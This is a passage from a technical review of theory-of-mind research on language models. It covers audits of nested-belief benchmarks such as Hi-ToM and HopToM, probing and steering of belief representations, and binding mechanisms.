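| DeepSeek-V3 | Gong and colleagues | 97.9 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 60.8 |
| o3 (reasoning) | Gong and colleagues | 99.6 | 91.2 | 73.3 | 62.5 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Lei and colleagues | 100 | 93.8 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Lei and colleagues | 100 | 88.8 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Lei and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
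| Qwen3.5-27B | Lei and colleagues | 100 | 95.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 |

With reasoning on, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy drops from 100% at order zero to 44.6% at order four. Its successor, Qwen3.5-27B, still gets 85% at order four. DeepSeek-V3 stays between 60% and 65% from order one to order four, and GPT-5.4 does better at order four than at order two.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how unstable the answers are. At order four, Qwen3-32B answered 58 of 240 questions correctly both with and without reasoning, another 49 only with reasoning, and 39 only without it. It answered 61% of the questions correctly in at least one mode, but no more than 45% in either mode alone.

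Conflicts in the answer key account for part of the decline. Hi-ToM contains every question twice, once with a prompt for an immediate answer and once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Both copies should have the same correct answer, but You and colleagues found that the key gives different answers for 138 of the 600 questions. Of the 120 questions at each order, none conflict at orders zero and one, 35 at order two, 48 at order three and 55 at order four. A respondent who gives the same answer to both copies of a conflicting question gets at least one marked wrong, and so can score at most 85% at order two, 80% at order three and 77% at order four. Gong and colleagues' counts add up to 240 questions per order, which suggests that they used both copies.

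Lei and colleagues seem to have avoided the conflicting labels through their choice of questions. Their method, which builds one character's perspective inside another's, scored 100% with two models. A consistent respondent could not score 100% if the test included both copies of a question with conflicting labels. With Gemini 3 Flash, the method scored 98.5%. When You and colleagues ran an adapted version with the same model on Hi-ToM, it scored 67.5%. Conflicting labels can lower a consistent respondent's score on the whole test by as little as 11.5 points, so differences in prompts or settings probably explain much of the gap.

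### How deep the deepest questions go

You and colleagues computed the effective order of the deepest questions in three tests. A question's effective order is the number of distinct events that settle its successive prefixes. The tests include ToMi (2019), which uses short stories on the Sally–Anne pattern, and ExploreToM (2025), which uses a program to search for stories that are hard for models.

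| Test | Deepest order | Questions | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

For Hi-ToM, 2.5% means three questions, all about stories with lies. About 54% of the missing depth comes from characters who share an event, as Ann and Ben do when they put the key in the drawer together. Another 33% comes from absences that don't affect the answer, such as when Ben leaves the room and returns before anyone touches the key. The remaining 13% comes from cases where a single claim or explicit statement settles several layers at once.

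The correct answer to a Hi-ToM question is also often the same as the answer to a shorter prefix or the object's true final location. The table gives the share of questions where this happens.

| Order | Mean effective order | Full effective order | Answer matches a shallower answer or the true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 1.68 | 9.2% | 79.2% |
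| 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% | 85.0% |

The 85% is the share of questions that at least one of several shortcuts would answer correctly. A model that relied on these shortcuts would score lower unless it chose the right one for each question. The share also tends to rise with order because longer chains have more prefixes to match. Even so, DeepSeek-V3's steady 60% is weak evidence that it follows four layers of belief, since shortcuts can produce the right answer to five out of six fourth-order questions.

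Worked examples can make such coincidences easier to exploit. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three small open models on Hi-ToM and found overall accuracies between 33% and 41%. When they added up to four answered questions from the same group of narratives to the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 41% to about 60%. The examples may have taught the models how to reason about the story. If the examples concerned the same story, the models may also have copied an answer that happened to fit.

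The audit depends on how You and colleagues encoded each story. They encoded the stories from the logs of the programs that generated them, then compared the answers these encodings implied with the published answers. The answers matched on 98.5% of the ExploreToM questions about locations. In ToMi, they matched on all 550 second-order questions labelled as needing theory of mind, but on only 68% of the 1,448 labelled as not needing it. You and colleagues attribute the mismatches in ToMi to labelling errors that other researchers had already reported.

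### Questions that need every layer

You and colleagues then built their own test, HopToM, by reversing the usual procedure. They decided who would learn what, who would know about it and which questions to ask before writing the story. Their plots include secret observers, people who are present but not paying attention, lies, honest mistakes, and characters who later discover what somebody else knew. Ten basic plots, each with ten variants, give 100 interactions, and each interaction appears as both a narrative and a dialogue.

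Every text has five questions with full effective order, one at each order from one to five. You et al. call these certified questions. Another four questions serve as controls. They look just as deep, but either fewer events settle them or their answers match those of shallower questions. The model has to answer without a list of options. The table gives accuracy on certified questions for four models that answered without extended thinking.

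| Model | Order 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Mean | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

Nesting cannot explain all the errors, because the models miss more than a quarter of the first-order questions on average. Gemini 3 Flash answered every first-order question correctly in Lei and colleagues' Hi-ToM sample, where it could reason step by step, but only 72.5% of them on HopToM. HopToM's plots are harder to follow, and a model that misreads one event may answer questions of any order incorrectly.

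Such misreadings could in principle cause the whole decline. If a model had to read every event that settles the answer correctly, and did so 73.5% of the time, it would correctly answer 54% of second-order questions, 40% of third-order, 29% of fourth-order and 21% of fifth-order ones. The actual means are close to these figures.

Another experiment by You and colleagues makes this explanation unlikely. They asked the same models only to convert each story into an event log, which a program then searched for the answer. On the narratives, this method, called HopTrace, correctly answered 70.3% of fourth-order and 81.0% of fifth-order questions. The models could therefore extract the relevant facts for most deep questions when asked to write them down, but usually failed to apply those facts when asked a nested question directly.

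Some certified questions still have the same answer as a shallower question. You et al. separated these from the rest for two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, whose internal workings they also examined. On certified questions of second order or higher, Gemma got 64% right and Qwen 56% when a simpler belief or the true state gave the same answer. When neither did, both models got 10% right.

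### Time to think

A model that writes out intermediate steps before answering can reread them and continue from there. This should help most when one perspective depends on another, and it does on HopToM. The table shows mean accuracy for the four commercial models.

| How the model answers certified questions | Order 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, both text formats | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
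| With a step-by-step prompt, narratives only | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| With extended thinking | – | – | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| HopTrace without extended thinking, narratives only | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |
| HopTrace with extended thinking | – | – | – | 83.2 | 85.8 |

Fourth-order accuracy is three times as high with extended thinking as with direct answers, so the low direct-answer scores in the first row understate what the models can do. Those scores are still the relevant ones for studying internal representations, because a model that has already written "Ann thinks Ben is outside" no longer needs to work that out internally.

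Gong and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that long deliberation itself causes models to make mistakes on complex questions about nested beliefs. On Hi-ToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse than DeepSeek-V3 on fourth-order questions, and R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

Some of the long wrong answers may instead be unfinished. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust it, and at four or five characters per token, English text reaches that limit at roughly the length where the errors cluster. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its overall score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. Either too much thinking or cut-off answers could account for this improvement. But if too much thinking were generally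 harmful on deep questions, the newer models' large gains on HopToM would be hard to explain.

### A list of options

You et al. also turned HopToM's narrative questions into multiple choice, with seven options. One is "I don't know", which is never correct. The remaining six are the right answer and five other states the story mentions for the same object. These five can include the object's true state and the answers to shallower questions.

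| Model | Certified, free answer | Certified, with options | Controls, free answer | Controls, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.2 | 89.2 | 32.5 | 96.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0 | 45.0 | 34.5 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.2 | 33.2 | 38.8 | 26.0 |

Guessing could account for Gemini's gain. If it answered 34% of the certified questions correctly without guessing and guessed among the six real options on the rest, it would score 45%. The same calculation gives 46% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it scored 89.2%. With options, Claude must have correctly answered at least five in six of the questions it had missed without them.

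The multiple-choice score may be too high because the options give the answer away, perhaps because the wrong ones are easy to eliminate. Alternatively, the open-ended score may be too low, and Claude can work out many more of these beliefs than its free answers suggest. This second explanation is hard to dismiss because Claude also did poorly on the controls, which are supposed to be easier. Without options, it scored 32.5% on them, barely more than the 28% it averaged on certified questions at the same orders. Something besides the extra layers of belief was apparently lowering its open-ended scores. Giving Claude the options without the story would help decide between the two explanations, since a high score would then have to come from the options.

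Until someone resolves this, HopToM's open-ended scores aren't a sound basis for ranking these models by their ability to follow nested beliefs. GPT-6 Sol is 20 points ahead of Claude on certified questions without options and 34 points behind with them. The effect of removing options also differs between tests. When Gong and colleagues removed the 15 options from Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1%, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning off fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. They found that reasoning models given options looked for ways to justify them instead of working through the story. Removing the options also shortened the prompt, which may have left more of these models' limited output for the answer.

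### How people do

You et al. gave three of their stories to 20 people from a Chinese online panel, so every figure below comes from 60 answers. Each participant answered 27 questions, taking 24 minutes on average, and could not go back to a story once the questions began.

| Questions | Order 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, % correct | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
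| Controls, % correct | – | 76.7 | 55.0 | 41.7 | 11.7 |

At fourth order, people got four of 60 certified answers right. But they missed more than 40% of the first-order questions too, and healthy adults can certainly work out what one person believes. Forgetting or misreading the story must explain many of those errors, and probably many of the errors at higher orders. The models had the text available throughout, so these results don't show that models are now better than people at tracking nested beliefs. Street and colleagues let some participants keep the story on the screen and found no significant effect, but their stories were only about 200 words long and each person judged one statement.

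Psychologists disagree about how far people can go under better conditions. Studies in the tradition behind Street and colleagues' test report that adults generally manage five levels, or four nested states not counting the respondent. In 2015 Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues argued in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* that people are better at this than earlier work suggested. Ross Wilson and colleagues questioned such claims in 2023, in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?* According to You and colleagues, Wilson's team showed that people could answer some deeply nested questions by following only part of the chain, and that performance dropped sharply when the researchers blocked this shortcut.

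The pilot results fit Wilson's argument at fourth order, where people did far better on the controls than on the certified questions. At third order their scores on the two were almost equal, and at fifth order they failed both. The pilot used three stories, so each of these comparisons depends on very few questions.

### Why the curves are uneven

Accuracy sometimes rises with an extra layer of nesting, so depth alone doesn't determine how hard a question is. Claude and Gemini do better at third order than at second on HopToM, GPT-6 Sol and Claude improve slightly from fourth to fifth, and people do almost twice as well at third order as at second.

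HopToM has 200 certified questions at each order, but they are not all independent because they come from ten plots. The variants of each plot change names, places, objects and wording but keep the same pattern of who knows what. A model that misunderstands one plot can therefore get 20 questions wrong, which lowers its accuracy by ten percentage points. HopTrace's results suggest that this happens. The program that searches the log applies the same rule at every order, yet second-order accuracy was between 64% and 70% for all four models, lower than their mean at fifth order. Accuracy would be roughly that low if the models regularly wrote a faulty log for the second-order questions from three of the ten plots.

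Accuracy also depends on where in the story the answer appears. In HopToM's certified questions, the longer the prefix, the earlier the event that settles it. A fifth-order answer therefore depends on one of the story's first events, so a model that tends to name an early location will sometimes be right. You et al. suggest that this explains the slight rise in accuracy at fifth order. A similar pattern appeared earlier in Hi-ToM, where GPT-4 did better on long stories when the answer was the first or last container mentioned.

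On Hi-ToM, coincidences can raise accuracy as order increases. GPT-5.4's accuracy rises from 60% at second order to 71% at fourth, a difference of nine questions out of 80. Over the same range, the share of answers that match a shallower answer or the true location rises from 67% to 85%. A similar effect may explain GPT-4's recovery after level four in the true-or-false test. Street and colleagues speculate that people switch to a different mental process for deeper nesting and that GPT-4 learned the pattern from human writing. The choice of statements is a simpler explanation, since there are only 14 per level and the stories sometimes state the nested belief outright.

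HopToM is the only one of these tests that guarantees a separate event for every layer, so the case for a steep decline on such questions depends heavily on a single preprint from October 2026. The same group wrote the stories, defined the rule for correct answers and built the method that scores best. HopTrace's program scores 100% on 90 of the questions when given correct logs, but this mostly confirms that the program and the answer key follow the same rule. Human agreement would be a better check on the key, but people in the pilot rarely gave the official answer to the deep questions. Another group could test whether accuracy really levels off after fourth order by writing its own plots and varying where the settling events occur.

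## What probes recover about first-order and second-order beliefs

A model that gets a nested question wrong may have failed to represent what Ann thinks Ben thinks, or it may have represented this but not used it in its answer. Probes can help tell these cases apart because they test whether the belief can be decoded from the model's activations. Researchers have decoded first-order beliefs from several language models this way. There is much less evidence about second-order beliefs. One study trained probes for them on two video models but reported the accuracies only as heat maps.

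### Building a belief probe

In Zhu and colleagues' barista story, Noor either sees or doesn't see a coworker swap her oat milk for almond milk, and a statement afterwards names one of the two milks. These combinations give four items, each with two labels.

| Noor sees the swap | Milk named in the statement | True for Noor | True for an all-knowing observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond | true | true |
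| yes | oat | false | false |
| no | almond | false | true |
| no | oat | true | false |

The two labels agree on half of the items, so a probe that tracks only what is really in the pitcher scores 50% on Noor's belief, the same as guessing. Noor's label also depends on a combination of two facts, what she saw and which milk the statement names. A linear rule that adds up these facts can get at most three of the four items right, so a linear probe that does better must be reading activations in which the model has already combined them.

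The observer's label is much easier to predict. In this story, the true statement always names the milk mentioned last, whatever Noor saw.

Zhu and colleagues probe the activations at the last token, after the statement. By then the model has already processed the belief it would need to check, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model inferred Noor's belief while processing the story. Testing that would require probing the activations at the end of the story, before any statement or question.

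The researcher then fits one logistic regression for each attention head or layer and tests it on items it has not seen. Ideally, the test items come from stories that were not used in training, because two versions of the same story share nearly all their words.

Reporting only the best head can make a result look better than it is. Mistral-7B, the model Zhu and colleagues mainly study, has 1,024 heads. If none of them carried any information about Noor's belief, the best one would still score about 61% by chance on a test of 200 items. A best score of 60% would therefore be little evidence that any head carries this information, but picking the best of 1,024 uninformative heads could not produce a score of 80%.

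### What Zhu and colleagues decoded

Probes recovered the observer's label from many of Mistral's attention heads, in all but the earliest layers. Far fewer heads allowed probes to recover the character's label. Probes on most heads predicted it at chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on held-out items.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a four-way probe that predicts both labels at once. It scores each row of the table above and converts the four scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probe worked for some heads, again mostly in the middle layers, so a single head can carry both perspectives and information about whether they agree. The probe also provides a direction in activation space for each combination, such as "true for the character, false for the observer".

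Zhu and colleagues tested whether these directions affect Mistral's answers by adding them to its activations while it answered two-option questions about similar stories. The last column gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

| Change to the activations | True belief, % | False belief, % | Both, % |
|---|---|---|---|
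| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "true for the observer" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "true for the character, false for the observer" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The unmodified Mistral model did worse than guessing on false-belief questions, even though probes could read the character's belief from some of its attention heads with over 80% accuracy. It mostly failed to use this information in its answers.

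The direction from the character's own probe made no useful difference. Only directions that also pushed the model away from what is true helped. Such a push could work trivially, because the right answer to a false-belief question is always the option that isn't really true. This probably explains the drop on true beliefs and part of the gain. It can't explain the whole gain, because a model that gave the same answer whether or not the character saw the change would get exactly one version right and score zero in the last column.

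### Twelve models and two controls

Zhu and colleagues probed two instruction-tuned models of about the same size. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to twelve models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, six from Meta's Llama-2 family and six from Pythia, a family of research models with public training data. The paper used the same kind of story but probed the residual stream at each layer instead of individual attention heads.

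Probes recovered the observer's label almost perfectly from most models, and with 95% accuracy even from the smallest, Pythia-70M. A model that small is unlikely to have much of a view about the world, so predicting this label probably requires little more than matching the statement to the end of the story. This weakens Zhu and colleagues' interpretation of the label as the model's own belief.

Probes' accuracy on the character's belief depended much more on the model. It was about 80% for Llama-2-13B and about 60% for Pythia-12B, a gap Bortoletto and colleagues attribute to Llama-2's training on nearly seven times as much text. Training a model to follow instructions also raised accuracy, by up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B, but made little difference for Llama-2-70B.

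A probe for the largest model has up to 16,385 parameters, enough to fit accidental patterns in a small training set. To check for this, Bortoletto and colleagues trained new probes on randomly shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. They also compressed the activations to a small number of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and the probes kept most of their accuracy with far fewer parameters.

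These checks make memorisation an unlikely explanation, but they can't show which property a probe has learned. If the true labels correlated with another feature of the stories, such as length, shuffling the labels would break that correlation too. The control would still score at chance, and the probe would look sound even if it had learned only length. The control would also fail to detect a probe that seems to read a nested belief but actually reads a simpler one.

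Small changes to the prompt also altered the results. Bortoletto and colleagues tried two changes that should make the belief harder to read: adding ten random tokens, and adding an irrelevant statement from another story. They also tried two that should make it easier: specifying that the belief statement was about the end of the story, and spelling out the character's initial belief. *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that accuracy was sensitive even to the changes that should have helped. A probe result from a single prompt may therefore not hold for another wording of the same story.

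Bortoletto and colleagues then tried to correct the models' answers. They averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong completions and added the resulting vector to the model's activations as it generated its answer. This improved the models' performance on several kinds of question about belief and action.

How much such an improvement reveals about the model's own workings depends on what it is compared with. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used a similar average-difference vector to try to make a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model name an object's colour in an imagined context instead of its real colour. The vector changed 48% of the answers, but twenty random vectors of the same size changed between 16% and 58%, so the constructed vector did no better than chance. A comparison with only one random vector could have made it look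 either better or worse than chance.

Zhu et al. and Bortoletto et al. decode only first-order beliefs. Their labels describe what one character believes about the world, not what one character believes about another's belief.

### Probes trained on second-order beliefs

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on second-order labels. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos of two coloured triangles moving between three rooms, with written descriptions.

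In one story, the white triangle enters the red room while the yellow triangle watches. Yellow then goes into the green room and closes the door. White comes out, sees the closed door and moves to the purple room. Just as white looks at the door, yellow opens it and sees white leaving. White therefore thinks that yellow thinks white is still in the red room, although yellow knows white has left.

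Li and colleagues used two models that accept video, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. For each attention head, they trained a probe to distinguish activations for the correct statement from those for an incorrect one. In this story, the correct statement is that yellow believes white is in the red room. On its own, that is a false first-order statement, so it is correct only as an answer to the question of what white thinks.

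The stories are well suited to testing nested belief. They come in four types, because white sees the door either open or closed, and yellow either leaves it that way or changes it at that moment. The nested answer matches yellow's own belief in two types and differs in the other two, so a probe that read only yellow's belief would score 100% on the first pair and 0% on the second. But Li and colleagues show second-order accuracy only as a grid of coloured cells, one per head, pooled across story types, and readers cannot tell from this whether any head is accurate on both pairs.

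The small validation sample is another concern. Li and colleagues set aside 148 samples for developing the probes and used 37 of them for validation. LLaVA-Next-Video has about a thousand heads. If each validation sample counted once and no head carried any information, about one head would still be expected to reach 76% by chance.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. In the two published examples where white is right about yellow, the printed answers are the reverse of what the stories imply. If the probes had been trained on labels like these, the "nested" answer would be the opposite of yellow's belief in all four types of story, so a probe could score 100% by reading yellow's belief and reversing it. The mistake is probably limited to the printed examples, because people who watched the videos and read the descriptions scored 99.9% on these questions.

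GridToM also doesn't offer a fair comparison between first-order and second-order beliefs. For first-order false beliefs, Li and colleagues compare a video showing only what the character could see with a video showing everything. An attention head's activations could differ between the two just because part of the picture is missing. For second-order beliefs, they compare right and wrong statements about the same events. Any difference in accuracy could come from this change of method.

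Li and colleagues also shifted the activations of the most accurate heads along the directions their probes had learned. With both video and text as input, the share of second-order scenarios in which Qwen2-VL answered both versions correctly rose from 15.4% to 24.2%. LLaVA-Next-Video's share rose from 0.2% to 10.2%. Guessing independently between the two options on each version would get both right 25% of the time, so the shift changed some answers but didn't give either model a working grasp of second-order belief.

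The team's next study, *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), includes no questions about one person's belief about another's. It trains probes on first-person videos of everyday activities, with questions about the camera wearer's goal, belief or next action. A typical belief is that a computer still needs more parts. The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on belief questions from 35.6% to 42.0%, and that of the 72-billion-parameter version from 43.6% to 59.8%.

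No one appears to have yet published how probe accuracy changes with order in text-only models, using probes trained on nested labels at each order and tested on items that separate nested beliefs from simpler ones. The steep decline in correct answers on tests such as HopToM can't substitute for this measurement. Probes recovered beliefs quite accurately from Mistral even though it answered false-belief questions poorly, so a model might fail fourth-order questions while the beliefs remain readable. A model might also answer correctly by looking up the relevant event at the last moment, without ever representing the nested belief at the token where a probe looks for it.

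### The problem of overlapping labels

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read what Ann thinks Ben thinks and tests it on 100 true-or-false items. On 67 of them, the nested belief and Ben's own belief have the same label. A probe that reads Ben's belief perfectly, but nothing about Ann's view of it, would score 67%. A probe that reads the nested belief but is right only two-thirds of the time would get about the same score.

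| What the probe reads | Correct where the labels agree | Correct where they differ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's own belief, perfectly | 67 of 67 | 0 of 33 | 67% |
| The nested belief, two-thirds of the time | 45 of 67 | 22 of 33 | 67% |

The overall score can't distinguish these probes, even though the first fails every item that could have shown it was reading a nested belief. This much overlap is realistic, since an audit of existing tests by You and colleagues found that most second-order questions did not need a separate event for each layer of belief.

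The training set needs equal numbers of items where the nested label matches Ben's and items where it differs, so that Ben's belief gives no information about the nested one. If the labels are true-or-false and the probe is trained and tested only on items where they differ, the nested label is always the opposite of Ben's. A probe can then score 100% by reading Ben's belief and reversing it.

Ann's own belief and the key's real location also need to be separated in the same way. With two hiding places, eight plots are enough to separate all of them. In each plot below, Ann and Ben both know where the key starts, and the key ends up in the box.

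| Ann's own belief | Ben's own belief | Plot where Ann thinks Ben thinks "box" | Plot where Ann thinks Ben thinks "drawer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| box | box | Ann moves the key from the drawer to the box while Ben openly watches. | Ann moves the key from the drawer to the box while Ben secretly watches. |
| box | drawer | Ann moves the key from the drawer to the box in front of Ben, who is looking at his phone. | Ann moves the key from the drawer to the box while Ben is away. |
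| drawer | box | Ann moves the key from the box to the drawer while Ben is away. Carol later puts it back, unseen. | Ben moves the key from the drawer to the box while Ann is away. |
| drawer | drawer | Ann moves the key from the box to the drawer while Ben secretly watches. Carol later puts it back, unseen. | Carol moves the key from the drawer to the box while both are away. |

Each row has one plot for each possible answer to where Ann thinks Ben thinks the key is. The key's location, Ann's belief and Ben's belief therefore don't predict that answer, even in combination. Swapping "box" and "drawer" throughout gives eight more plots, so the key doesn't always end up in the same place.

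Even with this design, a probe could rely on simpler cues. The key's starting place matches the nested answer in six of the eight plots, so a probe that read the first place mentioned would score 75%. Adding a second version of each plot, in which Ann and Ben first move the key together from the other place, would lower that score to 50%. The reversed chain, [Ben, Ann], has the same answer as [Ann, Ben] in five of the eight original plots, so a researcher would have to add more plots or report accuracy separately on the other three to show that a probe distinguishes the two chains.

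The number of plots needed to separate a nested belief from simpler answers grows quickly with its order. Two characters have two belief chains at every order, so a third-order belief must be separated from five simpler answers: the real location, two first-order beliefs and two second-order ones. With two hiding places, a complete design has 16 combinations at second order, 64 at third and 256 at fourth, though some may not fit any sensible story. Balancing the nested answer against each simpler answer separately would take fewer plots, but a probe could still succeed by combining several simpler answers.

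To measure how accuracy changes with order, a researcher could train probes for every order on the same stories, at the same token, with the same number of training items. The researcher should choose the best layer using a separate set of stories, so that a lucky choice doesn't inflate the final score, and should compare each higher-order result with how well probes recover lower-order beliefs from the same activations. If a model's second-order probe scores 60% and its first-order probe scores 95% on the same stories, the extra level of nesting is a plausible cause of the gap, but if both score 60%, the model may not have tracked the story's events.

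### Whose belief is it?

Even with perfectly separated labels, a probe shows only that some content is readable at some token, not that the model has tied the content to the right character. Steele and colleagues ran a test of this kind with objects that each have one colour in reality and another in a painting.

The first test used a single object, such as a cup whose real colour is blue but which a painting shows as green. The text then mentions the cup once more. At this final word "cup", a probe on the Qwen model recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted colour with 94%. Guessing among the four possible colours would give 25%. Probing still recovered the second colour with 89% to 95% accuracy when other contexts, including a dream, a film and somebody's belief, replaced the painting.

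The 96% result does not show that the model stores the cup's colours at the word "cup", because the scene had no other object whose colours the probe could have picked up. When Steele and colleagues added a second object, such as a bowl that is red in reality and brown in the painting, the cup's colours were only slightly easier to decode at the word "cup" than the bowl's. The difference was 7 percentage points on Qwen and 9 on Pythia-2.8B, and it vanished after about 16 sentences of unrelated text.

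This does not mean the models confused the cup with the bowl. In a retrieval test with two objects and two contexts, Qwen scored 85% and Pythia 45%. Steele and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve a colour from the earlier text when they need it, instead of storing it in a well-separated form at the object's name.

The two-object test compares reality with a painting, so it is not direct evidence about beliefs, but a probe for nested belief faces the same difficulty. If a probe can read "drawer" at the end of the key story, the word might represent what Ann thinks Ben thinks, where the key started, or what Ben believed before he looked through the window. A researcher would have to decode the other beliefs at the same token and show that the intended one stands out. The stories would also have to be equally long at every order. Otherwise, accuracy might fall on deeper questions only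 because more text lies between the relevant event and the token where the probe reads.

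## How models bind characters to what they believe

Steele and colleagues concluded that models fetch an object's colour from the earlier text when they need it. To fetch the right colour, a model must track which colour belongs to which object, a task researchers call binding. For example, if a sentence mentions a green square and a blue circle, a model that kept only those four words, without their pairings, could not identify the circle's colour. Researchers first studied binding in texts unrelated to beliefs, and that work led to the most detailed account of how models track beliefs.

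### One label for both halves of a pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model attaches the same internal label, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. Most of their experiments use short texts about where people live, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. In their account, the model puts one label on "Alice" and "France" and a different one on "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about which city Bob lives in, it looks for the country with Bob's label.

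The label seems to be a vector that the model adds to whatever else it stores at the word:

activation at "France" = vector for France + label of the first pair.

If this is right, swapping the labels should make the model swap the residents. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second labels from 500 samples. They added it to the activations of the first country and subtracted it from those of the second, then did the same with the people. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, measured against the original text.

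| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person, % | Questions about the second person, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0 | 3 |
| Swap the people's labels | 0 | 1 |
| Swap both | 97 | 99 |
| Random vectors of the same size | 97–98 | 100 |

Guessing between the two countries would give 50%, so scores near zero mean that the model almost always placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When both sets of labels were swapped, the effects cancelled out, as they should if only the match between the labels matters.

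Labels estimated from one kind of text also work in another. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's labels with ones estimated from sentences about coloured shapes, and the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly. Labels estimated from the same kind of text as the test gave 88%, and random ones gave 31%, about the same as guessing. Similar swaps worked on every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families, and they worked better as the models got bigger. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task on which models bind in a way that doesn't use binding IDs.

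### The label is a place in a sequence

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, investigated what such a label contains. Their texts put seven objects in separate boxes, with the coffee in Box Z, and end with "Box Z contains the". They recorded the activations at the box's name in that last phrase and computed their principal components. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text had introduced them. They call this code an ordering ID.

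Pushing the activations along that direction changed the answer. In one example, the objects after the coffee were a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. As the push grew from one step to six, the model said that Box Z contained the stone, the map, the map again, the string, the watch and the meat. It missed the coat because each place in the sequence covers a range along that direction, and steps of a fixed length can land twice in one range and skip the next.

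To test whether an ordering ID just records how many words came before, Dai and colleagues put filler of varying length in front of the text. The position along the line correlated highly with the order of the boxes and almost not at all with the length of the filler.

Dai and colleagues also rewrote the texts so that objects and boxes appeared one after another with no relation between them, and the order code survived nearly intact. The code therefore reflects an item's position among items of its kind and carries little information about whether the coffee is in the box. This rarely matters in ordinary sentences, because the first object usually goes with the first box. It could matter a good deal in a story about beliefs, where two characters can handle the same key and one can see what the other does. When they tested texts in which several objects shared a box, an object's code still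 tended to lie closer to its own box's code than to the codes of other boxes.

### Longer lists need more than a count

Two or three pairs are easy to number. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 pairs and found that models combine the order code with two other signals. Their method depends on two texts in which each signal leads to a different answer.

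The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. In the counterfactual, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copy the last token's residual stream from the counterfactual run into the original run, just before the model retrieves its answer.

| What the copied state contains | New answer to the original question |
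|---|---|
| "The second pair" (positional signal) | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical signal) | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" (reflexive signal) | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

The reflexive signal helps the model answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" Information in a transformer flows only forward, so the model cannot store "tea" at the earlier word "Tim". But it can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea", retrieve that pointer when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to the name.

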